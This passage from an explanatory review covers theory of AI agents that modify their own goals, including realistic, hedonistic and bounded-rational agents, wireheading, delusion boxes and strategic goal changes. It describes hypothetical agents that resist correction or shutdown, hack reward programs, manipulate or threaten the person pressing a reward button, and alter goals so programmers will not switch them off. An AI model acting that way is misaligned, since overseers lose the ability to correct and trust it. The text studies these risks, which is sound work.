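V is the value of following the policy named in the brackets from then on, which the agent works out by applying the same formula to each later action. Both formulas use the present function u for every later step. They differ in a single symbol. An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy π will go on making its choices whatever it does to itself, while a realistic agent expects the new policy π′ to take over. (An agent can also score the future with whatever function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues call that agent hedonistic and show that it does want to modify itself.)

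Suppose the paperclip machine earns 1 per step while it wants paperclips. If it switched to staples, it would make a tenth as many paperclips, so its present utility function would value each later step at only 0.1. With γ at 0.9, keeping the goal is worth 10. A realistic machine values switching at 1 for the current step, which the switch doesn't affect, plus 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 for the rest. The total is 1.9, so it keeps its goal. An ignorant machine calculates 10 either way, because it assumes that it will keep making paperclips at the full rate after the switch.

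Theorem 15 of the paper generalises the ignorant machine's indifference. If two actions have the same world part but different modifications, the ignorant formula predicts the same later choices after both. The two actions must then have the same value, provided nothing else in the calculation depends on modifications. An ignorant agent is therefore optimal by its own formula whether or not it modifies itself. It doesn't want staples, but it also has no reason to avoid damaging its own circuits by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that might drive into a rock and damage its computer.

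An agent can know that it is able to modify itself and still use the ignorant formula, which leaves that knowledge out of the calculation of value.

Theorem 16 covers realistic agents. Suppose the initial policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic formula with the original function u₁. The agent may then replace its policy at any step, and π_t is whatever policy it has at step t. For every history h that the agent's own choices can lead to, whatever percepts it receives along the way,

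Q_re(h, π_t(h)) = Q_re(h, π₁(h))

with u₁ doing the scoring on both sides. In other words, the agent may rewrite itself a thousand times, but by its original goals it will always act as well as it would have with its original policy. Changing the utility function counts as a special case, because for a realistic agent the new function matters only through the policy that it leads to.

The proof works forward one step at a time. The agent's first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose its choices have been optimal up to some step, and it considers installing a policy that would act badly after one particular percept. It could take the same world action and install π₁ instead, which would do strictly better after that percept and at least as well after every other percept. Because the model gives every percept a positive probability, the bad policy is strictly worse on average. An agent that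 is choosing optimally will therefore not install it, so its next choice will also be optimal, and the argument repeats.

Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological", since these agents maximise the expected value of their original utility. Less obviously, a series of modifications cannot gradually lead such an agent away from its original goals if each modification is optimal when the agent makes it.

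Proposition 4 of a 2012 paper by Bill Hibbard had established that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily. The difference matters because Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent that is indifferent to rewiring itself has an optimal policy of leaving itself alone, but it may follow another optimal policy and rewire itself.

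Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent can still modify itself in some ways. It can halve all its utilities, which leaves its preferences the same, or replace its code with a faster version that makes the same choices. Everitt and colleagues see it as an advantage that the utility function doesn't have to penalise self-modification, because a penalty might rule out useful changes of this kind.

The guarantee also covers only the actions the agent actually takes. A chess program that always opens with its king's pawn could install a successor that would play terribly after opening with the queen's pawn. The formula doesn't penalize this, because the program never expects to be in that position. The guarantee still holds if the opponent replies unexpectedly, because the theorem covers all percepts, but it could fail if the program itself made an unexpected move.

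Both theorems assume "modification independence", meaning that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the next percept depend only on the world parts of the history. This assumption excludes all of Omohundro's exceptions. If an agent cares about the form of its own utility function, its utility depends on its modifications. If deleting part of the function frees memory that helps it make paperclips, or if other people treat it differently once its goals change, its observations depend on its modifications. The theorems therefore apply where a change of goals affects the world only through the agent's later choices.

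The theorem also doesn't cover changes that someone else makes to the agent, or tampering with the percepts that the utility function takes as input. For example, a chess agent that would never rewrite its utility function to always return 1 might still hack the program that reports who won.

Everitt and colleagues also see drawbacks in realistic agents. If the designers got u₁ wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to stop the learning and keep its original function. If they made it explore at random to learn more about the world, it may remove the exploration because each random step lowers its expected utility.

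### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study four kinds of agent that fall slightly short, each with an error no larger than some small number ε. One chooses slightly worse actions than the best available. The others choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a slightly wrong discount factor.

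Only the agent that chooses badly can get steadily worse over time. Tětek and colleagues measure how much value it might lose from step t onwards, compared with what it could still have attained, and find that the worst case is

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

up to a constant factor. The second term is simply all the value there is. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, that is 10. The possible loss starts at 0.01, reaches about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and by step 67 the agent may have lost everything.

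Discounting explains the growth. An agent that tolerates mistakes worth up to 0.01 measures them from the present, so a distant disaster looks small. Suppose it considers a new utility function that would make it pursue paperclips for 66 steps and then something worthless forever. The loss will be 10 when it comes, but today it is worth only 10 × 0.9^66, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent might accept the change. If it couldn't modify itself, it would still want paperclips at step 67, and would then tolerate only small mistakes as measured at that time.

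Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. If γ is 0.5, the possible loss doubles at every step and takes only eight steps to grow from 0.01 to everything the agent could have.

An agent with slightly wrong knowledge is safer in this respect. It may be aiming at the wrong thing, but it will not install a successor that does worse by its own lights, so the error stays where it was. Tětek and colleagues put the worst loss from a wrong utility function at 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers as before. For wrong beliefs it is

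2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 1.65. That is a sizeable share of 10, but neither figure grows with time, and neither is larger than the loss that the same agent would risk if it could not modify itself. An agent that combines wrong knowledge with imperfect choices can decline exponentially, because the imperfect choices are enough to cause the decline.

These are worst cases, in which the agent makes the most damaging mistake its error allows, can modify itself in any way at any time, and is never corrected by a human. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will perform this badly, though they suspect that more realistic models of error would show a similar pattern. Still, the result limits the goal-preservation argument, because an agent with an excellent reason to keep its goals can lose them if it is careless about small losses in utility and discounts the future.

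### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Some philosophers deny that an agent makes a mistake by abandoning its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating this requirement. Before the agent drops the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it. Afterwards, the goal is no longer one of its ends, so the agent doesn't need to take any means to it.

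They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom and Omohundro rely only on means-rationality, because they want their conclusion to apply to any goal, however pointless. They therefore cannot reply that the goal was worth keeping. Southan, discussing the paper online, accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He denies only that dropping the goal is irrational, and he does not predict what agents will do.

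This view has some precedent. On the wide-scope account, it is irrational to intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it while not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape this combination. A student who intends to pass a test but not to study can decide to study, give up on passing, or stop believing that she needs to study. Critics object that these are not equally rational, and that giving up the belief looks especially bad. But if giving up the end is acceptable at all, it is hard to see why a paperclip machine should not be allowed to give up its goal.

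The most direct reply comes from a critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, who adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, whatever she does on the second day, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting a necessary means to it.

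Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the means it will lack is the goal itself, since the agent will then never fail to achieve a goal that it has at the time. The critic answers that an agent is instrumentally irrational when it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, and Marian fails to take them on the first day. Failing to achieve a goal isn't enough to make an agent irrational, since people often fail through bad luck.

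Southan and a commenter disagree about whether an agent can fail at a goal it has dropped. In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. The commenter counts one failure if she drops the goal and none if she keeps it. Southan counts none in either case, because although she fails by "the goal", it is no longer "her goal" by Tuesday.

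Each of them uses a different rule for scoring the future, and applying each rule to the paperclip machine shows what it implies. If the machine switches, it makes all 100 paperclips after the switch.

| What the machine counts | Keep the goal | Switch to staples | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 1,000 | 100 | Keeps the goal |
| Paperclips made while it wants paperclips | 1,000 | 0 | Keeps the goal |
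| Items it wants at the time it makes them | 1,000 | 5,000 | Switches |
| Failures at a goal it has at the time | 0 | 0 | Either |

The last row uses Southan's way of counting, which makes the machine indifferent only when success is certain. If the machine might fail to make its paperclips and wanted to minimise such failures, it would have a reason to drop all its goals, because without goals it couldn't fail. Southan claims only that instrumental rationality requires nothing beyond avoiding these failures, not that agents should minimise them.

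The objection fails for an agent with a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Such a function ranks whole outcomes, so a paperclip maximiser ranks an outcome with 1,000 paperclips above one with 100, whatever it will want when the paperclips exist. Switching goals would therefore have lower expected utility under its current function. An agent that didn't care about paperclips made after it stopped wanting them would have a different utility function, closer to the second row of the table, and would still keep its goal.

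The objection is stronger against the claim that means-end rationality alone requires any agent with a goal to keep it. Southan defines a goal as just something the agent intends to bring about, and that intention alone doesn't determine how to rank futures in which the agent no longer has it. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument needs the further premise that the agent judges those futures by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues build this premise into the realistic formula, so their theorem can't prove it.

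Some commenters think Southan's kind of goal isn't a goal. One says that if he told his boss he had a goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it, he would be lying. Southan replied that he needed to say more about this and was writing another paper on it. Others suspect Southan is describing a short-sighted agent that counts only the paperclips it will make in the next step. Such an agent would be indifferent between two actions that each make ten paperclips now, even if one of them also turned it into a cake maker. An agent that looked two steps ahead would usually see the difference. Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness, and his claim about Marian is indeed the same however far ahead she looks.

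The dispute also affects how much the murder pill proves. Gandhi thinks murder is wrong, and Southan allows that an agent who believes this may have a reason to avoid becoming a murderer. But the goal-preservation argument is supposed to work for agents with no moral beliefs. A person may also have a reason to keep a goal because losing it would make her life go worse, and a machine may have no welfare to lose. Without these extra reasons, the case for keeping the goal depends on whether the agent, while it still has the goal, cares about what happens after the goal is gone. Gandhi does, since he doesn't want the murders to happen even if he would approve of them by then. For a similar reason, a complete egoist might resist a pill that would make him generous, with no moral belief involved.

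Whether real machines would care in this way depends on how people build them. One commenter expects they will, because humans mostly do, current AI systems seem to, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it is a narrower claim than the one Omohundro and Bostrom wanted, which was supposed to hold for a superintelligence unlike anything people have built.

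## Agents that value their own utility reading

A utility maximiser whose function counts paperclips would not replace it with one that is easier to satisfy, such as one that always returns the highest possible number, because it scores the future by the function it has now.

Still, someone could build a machine that scores the future by whatever utility function it has at that point. It would value its own utility reading, the number its machinery computes or stores as its utility. It would care about paperclips only as long as they raised that number.

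### The hedonistic value function

The hedonistic agents in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* work this way, though the model leaves open whether they feel anything. With the same symbols as in the ignorant and realistic formulas, and u′ for the utility function that action a installs, the hedonistic value of a is

Q_he(h, a) = E[u′(h, a, e) + γ × V_he(π; h, a, e)]

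A realistic agent scores every step with its present utility function u, whereas a hedonistic agent scores the current step with u′ and each later step with the function it will have installed by then.

By Theorem 14, an agent that values its own utility reading maximizes value by installing, at every step, a utility function that returns 1 for every history. Each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A policy that always installs the constant function gets 1 per step, so it reaches this limit whatever else it does. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 10. A hedonistic paperclip machine that expected 0.6 per step from making paperclips would value that work at 6 and the rewrite at 10.

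The formula assumes that π will go on choosing the agent's actions, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts its later policies. The machine can foresee that it will stop making paperclips and still prefer the rewrite, because its formula gives no weight to paperclips the machine will no longer want.

Other utility functions are as good for a hedonistic agent as the constant function. For any policy, there is a utility function that returns 1 when the agent's latest action fits that policy and 0 otherwise. The agent could therefore install a function that rewards whatever it was already going to do. The theorem implies that the agent has no reason to prefer useful work, but not that it will become idle.

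Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, based on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer expects it to search for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility function to "return 1". Its utility reading then stays at 1 unless someone restores the old function. A realistic agent could find the same bug and leave it alone, because a future self satisfied with any result would win fewer games.

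If the agent still uses the hedonistic formula after the rewrite, it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring the chess function, because that could lower its later readings. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off if the steps after shutdown count as 0, since it would lose all the utility it could have had from them. If it applies the constant function to those steps too, they count as 1 and it loses nothing by being switched off. Everitt and colleagues consider both possibilities. The worse one is an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its reading. They point out that computer viruses, which are very simple survival agents, can already be hard to stop.

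### How high a reading can go

The proof of Theorem 14 requires a highest possible utility. Without one, the agent has no best choice, because for any c, a utility function that always returns c is worth c/(1 − γ), and one that always returns c + 1 is worth more. An agent that would install only the best function would therefore never install one.

An online post, *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, describes a simple game with a similar problem. At each step the agent plays a or b. If it first plays b at step n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it never plays b, its utility is 0. Waiting one more step is always better than playing b now, so an agent that insists on the highest value waits forever and gets 0. The post suggests settling for a policy whose utility is within some small distance of the limit, which is 1 in this game. An agent willing to accept a utility less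 than 0.01 below the limit could play b at step 101. This remedy doesn't help an agent whose readings have no upper limit, because it has no limit to get close to.

A machine's memory limits how high its utility reading can go. A register of n bits can store whole numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum. If the machine could extend the register, it would have a reason to turn everything within reach into memory for storing a larger reading.

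Unbounded utilities can cause a more basic problem than the lack of a best option. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include all computable functions. If the agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, on assumptions that de Blanc considers mostly plausible. *Universal agents and utility functions* (Heinisch) avoids this by letting the agent have only finitely many possible perceptions, so that its expected utility is always finite. Even then, an agent free to install any constant utility function would have no best one.

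An agent that values its utility reading would also gain by adding a million to every utility in its memory, if its scale allowed values that high. To this agent, the register holding 1,000,006 is a different outcome from the register holding 6. The edit changes which outcome occurs rather than only renumbering the same outcomes, so the theorem that adding a constant to a utility function leaves preferences unchanged doesn't apply.

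The chess agent has not become a utility monster. A monster would turn extra resources into huge gains, but the agent's reading is 1 whether it has one computer or every computer on Earth. A rule that maximised the sum of readings might keep the agent running, but it would give any spare resources to someone whose reading could still go up.

An agent with a utility reading of a billion would not be a utility monster if the number stayed the same whatever anyone gave it. The reading also would not show that the agent's life was going well or that others owed it anything, since a thermostat could store the same number in its memory.

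### Corrupting the inputs

An agent can also raise its utility reading without changing its utility function, by feeding the function false information. The chess agent would do this if it hacked the program that reports the winner.

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner connected wires to the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats press levers to send current through them. The rats preferred pressing the levers to eating. "Wireheading" now refers to several ways of getting a reward without doing what the reward is for. Everitt and colleagues use it for subverting evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and exclude changes to the utility function. Miller and colleagues use it more broadly, for picking a utility function that is easy to satisfy or tampering with the meter that measures success.

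*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies false inputs with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent, and the agent can program it to change any observation before receiving it. Four agents, which differ mainly in their utility functions, have access to the box.

The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward it receives, a number between 0 and 1 that is part of each observation. It programs the box to set the reward to 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. Suppose it thinks there is a box with probability p and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth more than p per step, and not using it is worth less than p × r + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

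p > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, it needs to be about 67% confident that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. The agent therefore programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If that takes 3 steps and achieving the goal honestly takes 10, using the box is worth p/8, where p is the agent's confidence that the box exists, and achieving the goal honestly is worth 1/1,024. The agent will therefore use the box even if p is only 1%.

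The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, so it values observations it didn't expect. It would learn nothing about the outside world from the output of a program it had written itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows its true environment, would not consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that avoids the box isn't necessarily useful, since one that wanted only knowledge would have no reason to make paperclips, for example.

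Ring and Orseau compare using the delusion box to human drug use. The reinforcement-learning agent can still see the world while it receives its false reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like human addicts in that they have to replace what they see.

The comparison can be extended to environments that can alter the agent's code. In one special case, the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. The box guarantees a reward of 1 as long as the code stays intact, so the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. The goal-seeking agent is less predictable. It might look for a safe place to use the box, or it might pursue its goal without the box unless that was too dangerous.

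An agent whose rewards come from people could also increase them by manipulating or replacing those people. Heinisch imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. It could threaten Bob, deceive him, or find someone else to press the button. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes scoring each action by the values people held before it, and giving an action a value of 0 if it makes people easier to please. For example, if a robot drugged a family so that they rated their dirty house at 1 instead of 0.1, it would get nothing for the increase, because the increase came from changing the family. This applies the goal-preservation rule to people's values. Hibbard admits that a proof of safety is hard to imagine, because the agent must learn from past actions which future ones would corrupt people's values.

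The delusion box works on the goal-seeking agent because that agent's goal is defined by what it observes. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* suggests defining the goal by what happens in the world, using a utility function that takes the world's program and the agent's actions as input. False observations would then not increase the agent's utility. Heinisch objected that the designer would still have to specify which worlds contained delusion boxes. The author replied that a world that feeds the agent false observations is one of the possible programs the agent would already be considering.

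That answer seems right if the function can find paperclips in any world program, but writing such a function would be very hard. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a related approach, in which the agent calculates utility from its model of the environment. The model must be accurate, but an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot himself.

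### Whether the reading was the goal all along

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI that tampers with its own measure of success is not a counterexample to goal preservation. They imagine an AI that supposedly has some goal X and measures its progress with a "utilometer", a unit in its memory. It discovers that it can raise the number more by tampering with the utilometer than by promoting X, so it tampers. An agent that judged the change by X would refuse. On their account, this AI wanted a high number on the utilometer all along, and X was only a means to it.

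This is literally true of the hedonistic agent. Each complete history, including every rewrite, can be scored by the discounted sum of its readings, and the rule for calculating this score never changes. Because the agent ranks its options by their expected score, the rule is its utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The function it rewrites is only a part of the world that affects the score. The agent would even protect its real goal by refusing an edit that made it pursue paperclips at the expense of its readings. Theorem 16, the guarantee for realistic agents, doesn't apply here because this utility function depends on the agent's modifications.

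However, the reply would make goal preservation true by definition if it were applied to every case. Suppose a fault turns a paperclip machine into a staple machine. If someone insists that the machine must always have wanted staples, no behaviour could count against the claim that agents keep their goals. Every policy is optimal for some utility function, so some function will always fit what the machine did. An ignorant agent might damage its own goals by accident, but that wouldn't mean it had wanted to.

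The reply that the machine wanted a high number explains the tampering only if that goal also predicts other behavior, preferably before the machine can reach its meter. Suppose the meter counts every paperclip twice. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to fix the meter, so that it can plan accurately, while one that wants a high number should leave it alone. Or suppose a second factory could make a thousand paperclips that the meter would never register. Only a machine that wants paperclips has a reason to build it. If the machine had ignored the factory and protected the faulty meter, that would be good evidence that it wanted a high number. If it had built the factory and fixed the meter, a malfunction or a later change of goals would better explain the tampering. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, likewise argues that whether an agent counts as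 wireheading depends on which goal we take it to have.

One commenter on Heinisch's essay makes the stronger claim that every such machine will wirehead. Any machine has to compute some measure and choose the behaviour that maximises it, so on this view it will always prefer to change the measure. The argument confuses the number a machine uses to choose an action with the number it will compute afterwards. A paperclip machine scores each plan by how many paperclips it expects from it. "Tamper with the meter" scores low because it leads to few paperclips. The meter would show a high number later, but the machine doesn't use that number to choose.

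### Agents that expect their goals to change

Before Everitt and colleagues published their theorems, Heinisch compared three agents whose utility functions can change over time. Agent 1 uses its present function and acts as if it will always have it. Agent 2 anticipates the changes and scores each step by the function it will have at that step. Agent 3 scores everything by the function it will have at the end. Agent 1 resembles the ignorant agent and Agent 2 the hedonistic one.

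She tests them with the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent maximal utility from then on if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action. Agent 3 accepts because the simpleton's utility function will determine how much the outcome is worth. Agent 1's choice depends on whether its present utility function takes being rewritten into account.

Agent 2 compares the utility it would lose now, measured by its present function, with the higher readings it would get later. Suppose it gets 0.6 per step, and accepting a new function would reduce the current step's utility to 0 but raise every later reading to 1. With one step left after this one, it would lose 0.6 and gain only 0.4, so it declines. With two, it would gain 0.8, so it accepts. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent wouldn't count the loss, because it scores even the current step by its new function.

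LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit* states that a utility-maximising agent would agree to become a simpleton in exchange for a reward, because the deal leads to the highest possible utility. That holds only if the agent values the reward. A paperclip maximiser should refuse unless the simpleton would make more paperclips. The entry adds that an agent that wrongly believed it had been offered this deal could end up with very little, because it could no longer act.

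Heinisch tentatively preferred Agent 2. She rejected Agent 3 because it would wirehead whenever it could, and Agent 1 because it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning it makes plans it will predictably abandon. A commenter illustrated the inconsistency with a game in which the agent chooses A or B twice, and a program changes its utility function between the choices.

| Choices | Utility before the change | Utility after the change |
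|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 chooses A, expecting to choose A again and get 10. After the change it chooses B, which gives the worst result by its original function. Agent 3 also starts with A, but it plans to choose B next and count the result as 10. An agent that foresaw the change but kept judging by its original function would start with B, because it would choose B next either way and it prefers 1 to −1.

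Another commenter proposed an agent of this last kind as an alternative to Heinisch's three. It is essentially the realistic agent, and it would refuse the Simpleton Gambit. Commenters also noted that Agent 2 would try to acquire functions that are easy to satisfy, and Heinisch agreed that it would probably wirehead if it had enough steps left. Dynamic consistency is therefore not enough to recommend an agent, since the hedonistic agent is consistent too. It always pursues the same discounted total of readings, but its plans may have nothing to do with paperclips or chess.

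It can be sensible for an agent to score outcomes by its future utility function when that function changes through learning. *Value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich without knowing whether the customer is at home or at work. It gives equal weight to two utility functions, one that values delivery to the home and one that values delivery to the office. It can find out where the customer is for a small penalty. Either delivery is worth 0.5 under its present mixture of functions, so finding out has no benefit. But the right delivery is worth 1 under the function it will have after finding out, which makes the penalty worthwhile.

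The drone could get the same result with a fixed utility function that gives 1 for delivering the sandwich to wherever the customer is. Guessing would then have an expected utility of 0.5, and finding out first would have an expected utility of 1 minus the utility lost by finding out. Learning the customer's location would change the drone's beliefs but not its goal.

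## When changing one's goals gets better treatment from others

Suppose the programmers of a paperclip machine can read its code and are thinking of switching it off. There is a 90% chance that they will do so if it values only paperclips, but only a 10% chance if it gives their wishes equal weight. If they leave it running, it will make 1,000 paperclips with its present goal or 500 with the mixed one. On average, it will therefore make 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 0.9 × 500 = 450 if it changes it. So a machine that values only paperclips should change its goal to give the programmers' wishes equal weight.

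Omohundro's remaining exception to goal preservation covers a machine that changes its utility function so that its programmers will treat it better. The machine still judges the change by its present utility function, and it gains only if the programmers believe the change is real.

### Credible commitment

A threat or promise is credible if others believe that the agent will carry it out. They often have reason to doubt this, because carrying it out would leave the agent worse off and would come too late to change the other side's choice. Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A general who burns the bridges behind his army can no longer retreat, so the enemy has reason to believe that his troops will fight. Schelling also discussed the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money. A victim who doubts that a businessman would bother to hurt him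 will still believe that a sadist would. Schelling concluded that "it may also be rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Strategic delegation*.

Instead of hiring the sadist, an agent that can rewrite its own code could, as Omohundro suggests, add a term to its utility function that values revenge even when revenge adds to its losses. Suppose a machine would lose 100 paperclips in a raid and another 30 by retaliating, but retaliation would make the raider regret the attack. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would not retaliate, because it would only lose more, so the raider attacks. A raider that notices the revenge term stays away, and the machine loses nothing. If the raider notices the term with probability p, the machine's expected loss is 130 × (1 − p). This is less than the ordinary maximiser's loss of 100 if p is more than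 3/13, or about 23%.

Miller and colleagues list three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function: the agent expects the change to lead to better results by its current function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its function. The first condition is probably sufficient by itself, but it will seldom hold without the other two. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would gain little from better treatment, so it would probably keep its current function.

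Other agents could observe a machine's utility function if it showed them its code. A group of machines might instead let a trusted program inspect their code and report only their utility functions. An agent's choices also reveal what it wants, unless it acts against its own interests to hide this.

An agent can sometimes do better by its current utility function, U, by replacing it. Replacing U helps only if the agent couldn't do as well by keeping U and following the policy that the new function would lead to. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a gunman with a brain scanner will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless your utility function changes. Acting as if it had changed won't help, because he checks the function itself. The best policy by U therefore includes replacing U.

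Theorem 16, the guarantee for realistic agents, assumes that an agent's modifications don't affect what it observes next. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* calls this "mainly a technical assumption", reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The theorem doesn't apply to the gunman's victim because the scanner violates this assumption. The victim is almost certain to be shot if it keeps its original utility function, but unlikely to be shot if it replaces it.

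The realistic way of valuing actions still works if the agent's predictions include these reactions. In the programmers' case, it values keeping the goal at 100 and changing it at 450.

Miller and colleagues present such cases as a challenge to a strong version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and the strong version says this is true in every environment. If a more intelligent agent sees more ways to gain by changing its goals, then in some environments its goals will depend on its intelligence. The weak version, which says only that each combination is possible in some environment, still holds because an agent without rivals has no one to influence. Miller and colleagues add that nothing in their analysis weakens the case that highly intelligent machines would be dangerous.

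### Promises, demands and castles

A machine can make a promise credible by changing its goals. In one of Miller and colleagues' games, Alice plays either Nice or Mean, and the machine promises to reward her if she plays Nice. Suppose Nice is worth 10 paperclips to the machine, Mean is worth nothing, and giving the reward uses up 3. Once Alice has played Nice, the machine does better by keeping the reward, since it then has 10 paperclips instead of 7. Alice expects this and plays Mean, so the machine gets nothing. If the machine visibly changes its goals so that breaking its word counts as a loss of more than 3 paperclips, it will give the reward, Alice will play Nice, and the machine will end up with 7.

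An agent that expects many such games might keep its word to protect its reputation, without changing its goals. But an agent that can rewrite itself could cheat Alice and then give itself a dislike of cheating so that the next partner would trust it. It therefore has less to lose from a bad reputation, and Alice has less reason to expect that concern for its reputation will keep it honest.

Refusing to make the change can also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare the change to a visible spell that forces people to tell the truth. If a defendant could cast it before a trial and didn't, the jury would trust him less than if no such spell existed.

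A visible change of goals can also help in bargaining. Two agents have to divide $100, and they get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them would find any share below $80 terrible, the other will probably accept $20, since that beats nothing. If both have this utility function, they get nothing.

The advantage therefore depends on how many others have made the same change. Suppose agents meet at random, two ordinary agents split the money evenly, and a fraction x of all agents demand $80. A demander earns 80 × (1 − x) on average, and an ordinary agent earns 50 × (1 − x) + 20x. The two averages are equal when x is 0.6, and everyone then averages $32, compared with $50 if nobody had changed. Who changes first also matters, because an agent facing a visible demander gets $20 by staying ordinary and nothing by becoming a demander too.

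An agent could use the same method against blackmail, by giving itself a strong aversion to paying. Blackmailers who knew this would probably leave it alone. But blackmail is hard to define. A demand for $80 out of $100 looks close to it, but a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95 is also making a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A badly defined aversion might stop the agent from buying coffee, or from bribing some of its enemies to change sides.

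In Pascal's mugging, a blackmailer relies on the size of the threat rather than its likelihood. Suppose a stranger claims that he can destroy 10¹⁵ paperclips, and the machine gives his claim a probability of 10⁻¹². The expected loss is still 1,000 paperclips, so the machine should hand over up to that many if doing so would remove the danger. The machine could visibly stop caring about such unlikely threats, or start to enjoy punishing people who make them.

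Miller and colleagues describe a case in which being unable to lie hurts a machine. The machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the machine finds out which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will raid the fields. If the machine can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its reports and raids the fields. If it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so an attacker who hears no announcement will know the castle is weak and destroy it.

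Suppose a raid lowers the machine's utility by 2 and losing the castle lowers it by 10. The machine loses 2 every time if it can lie. Without that ability it also can't keep a secret, and it loses an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If a raid lowered its utility by 6 instead, the machine would do better as an honest defender.

An agent might even change its goals so that enemies trying to harm it serve its original goals instead. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet such enemies could change its utility function so that green paperclips are terrible for it, and make sure that others can see the change. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and each one would be a gain by its original function. This works only if the enemies want to frustrate whatever the machine values at the time, rather than, for example, to take its steel. The machine would also have a new reason to destroy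 green paperclips, so it would have to expect its enemies to make more than it could destroy.

### Firms that hire managers with different goals

Economists have developed the same idea for firms and call it strategic delegation. An owner who wants profit may earn more by publicly hiring a manager who wants something else. John Vickers published a model of this in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* followed in 1987.

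In a simple model, two firms sell the same product and choose how much to make, q₁ and q₂. Each unit sells for 1 − q₁ − q₂ more than it costs to make, so firm 1 earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). Firm 1 earns the most by making (1 − q₂)/2, and firm 2 by making (1 − q₁)/2. Both therefore make 1/3 and earn 1/9.

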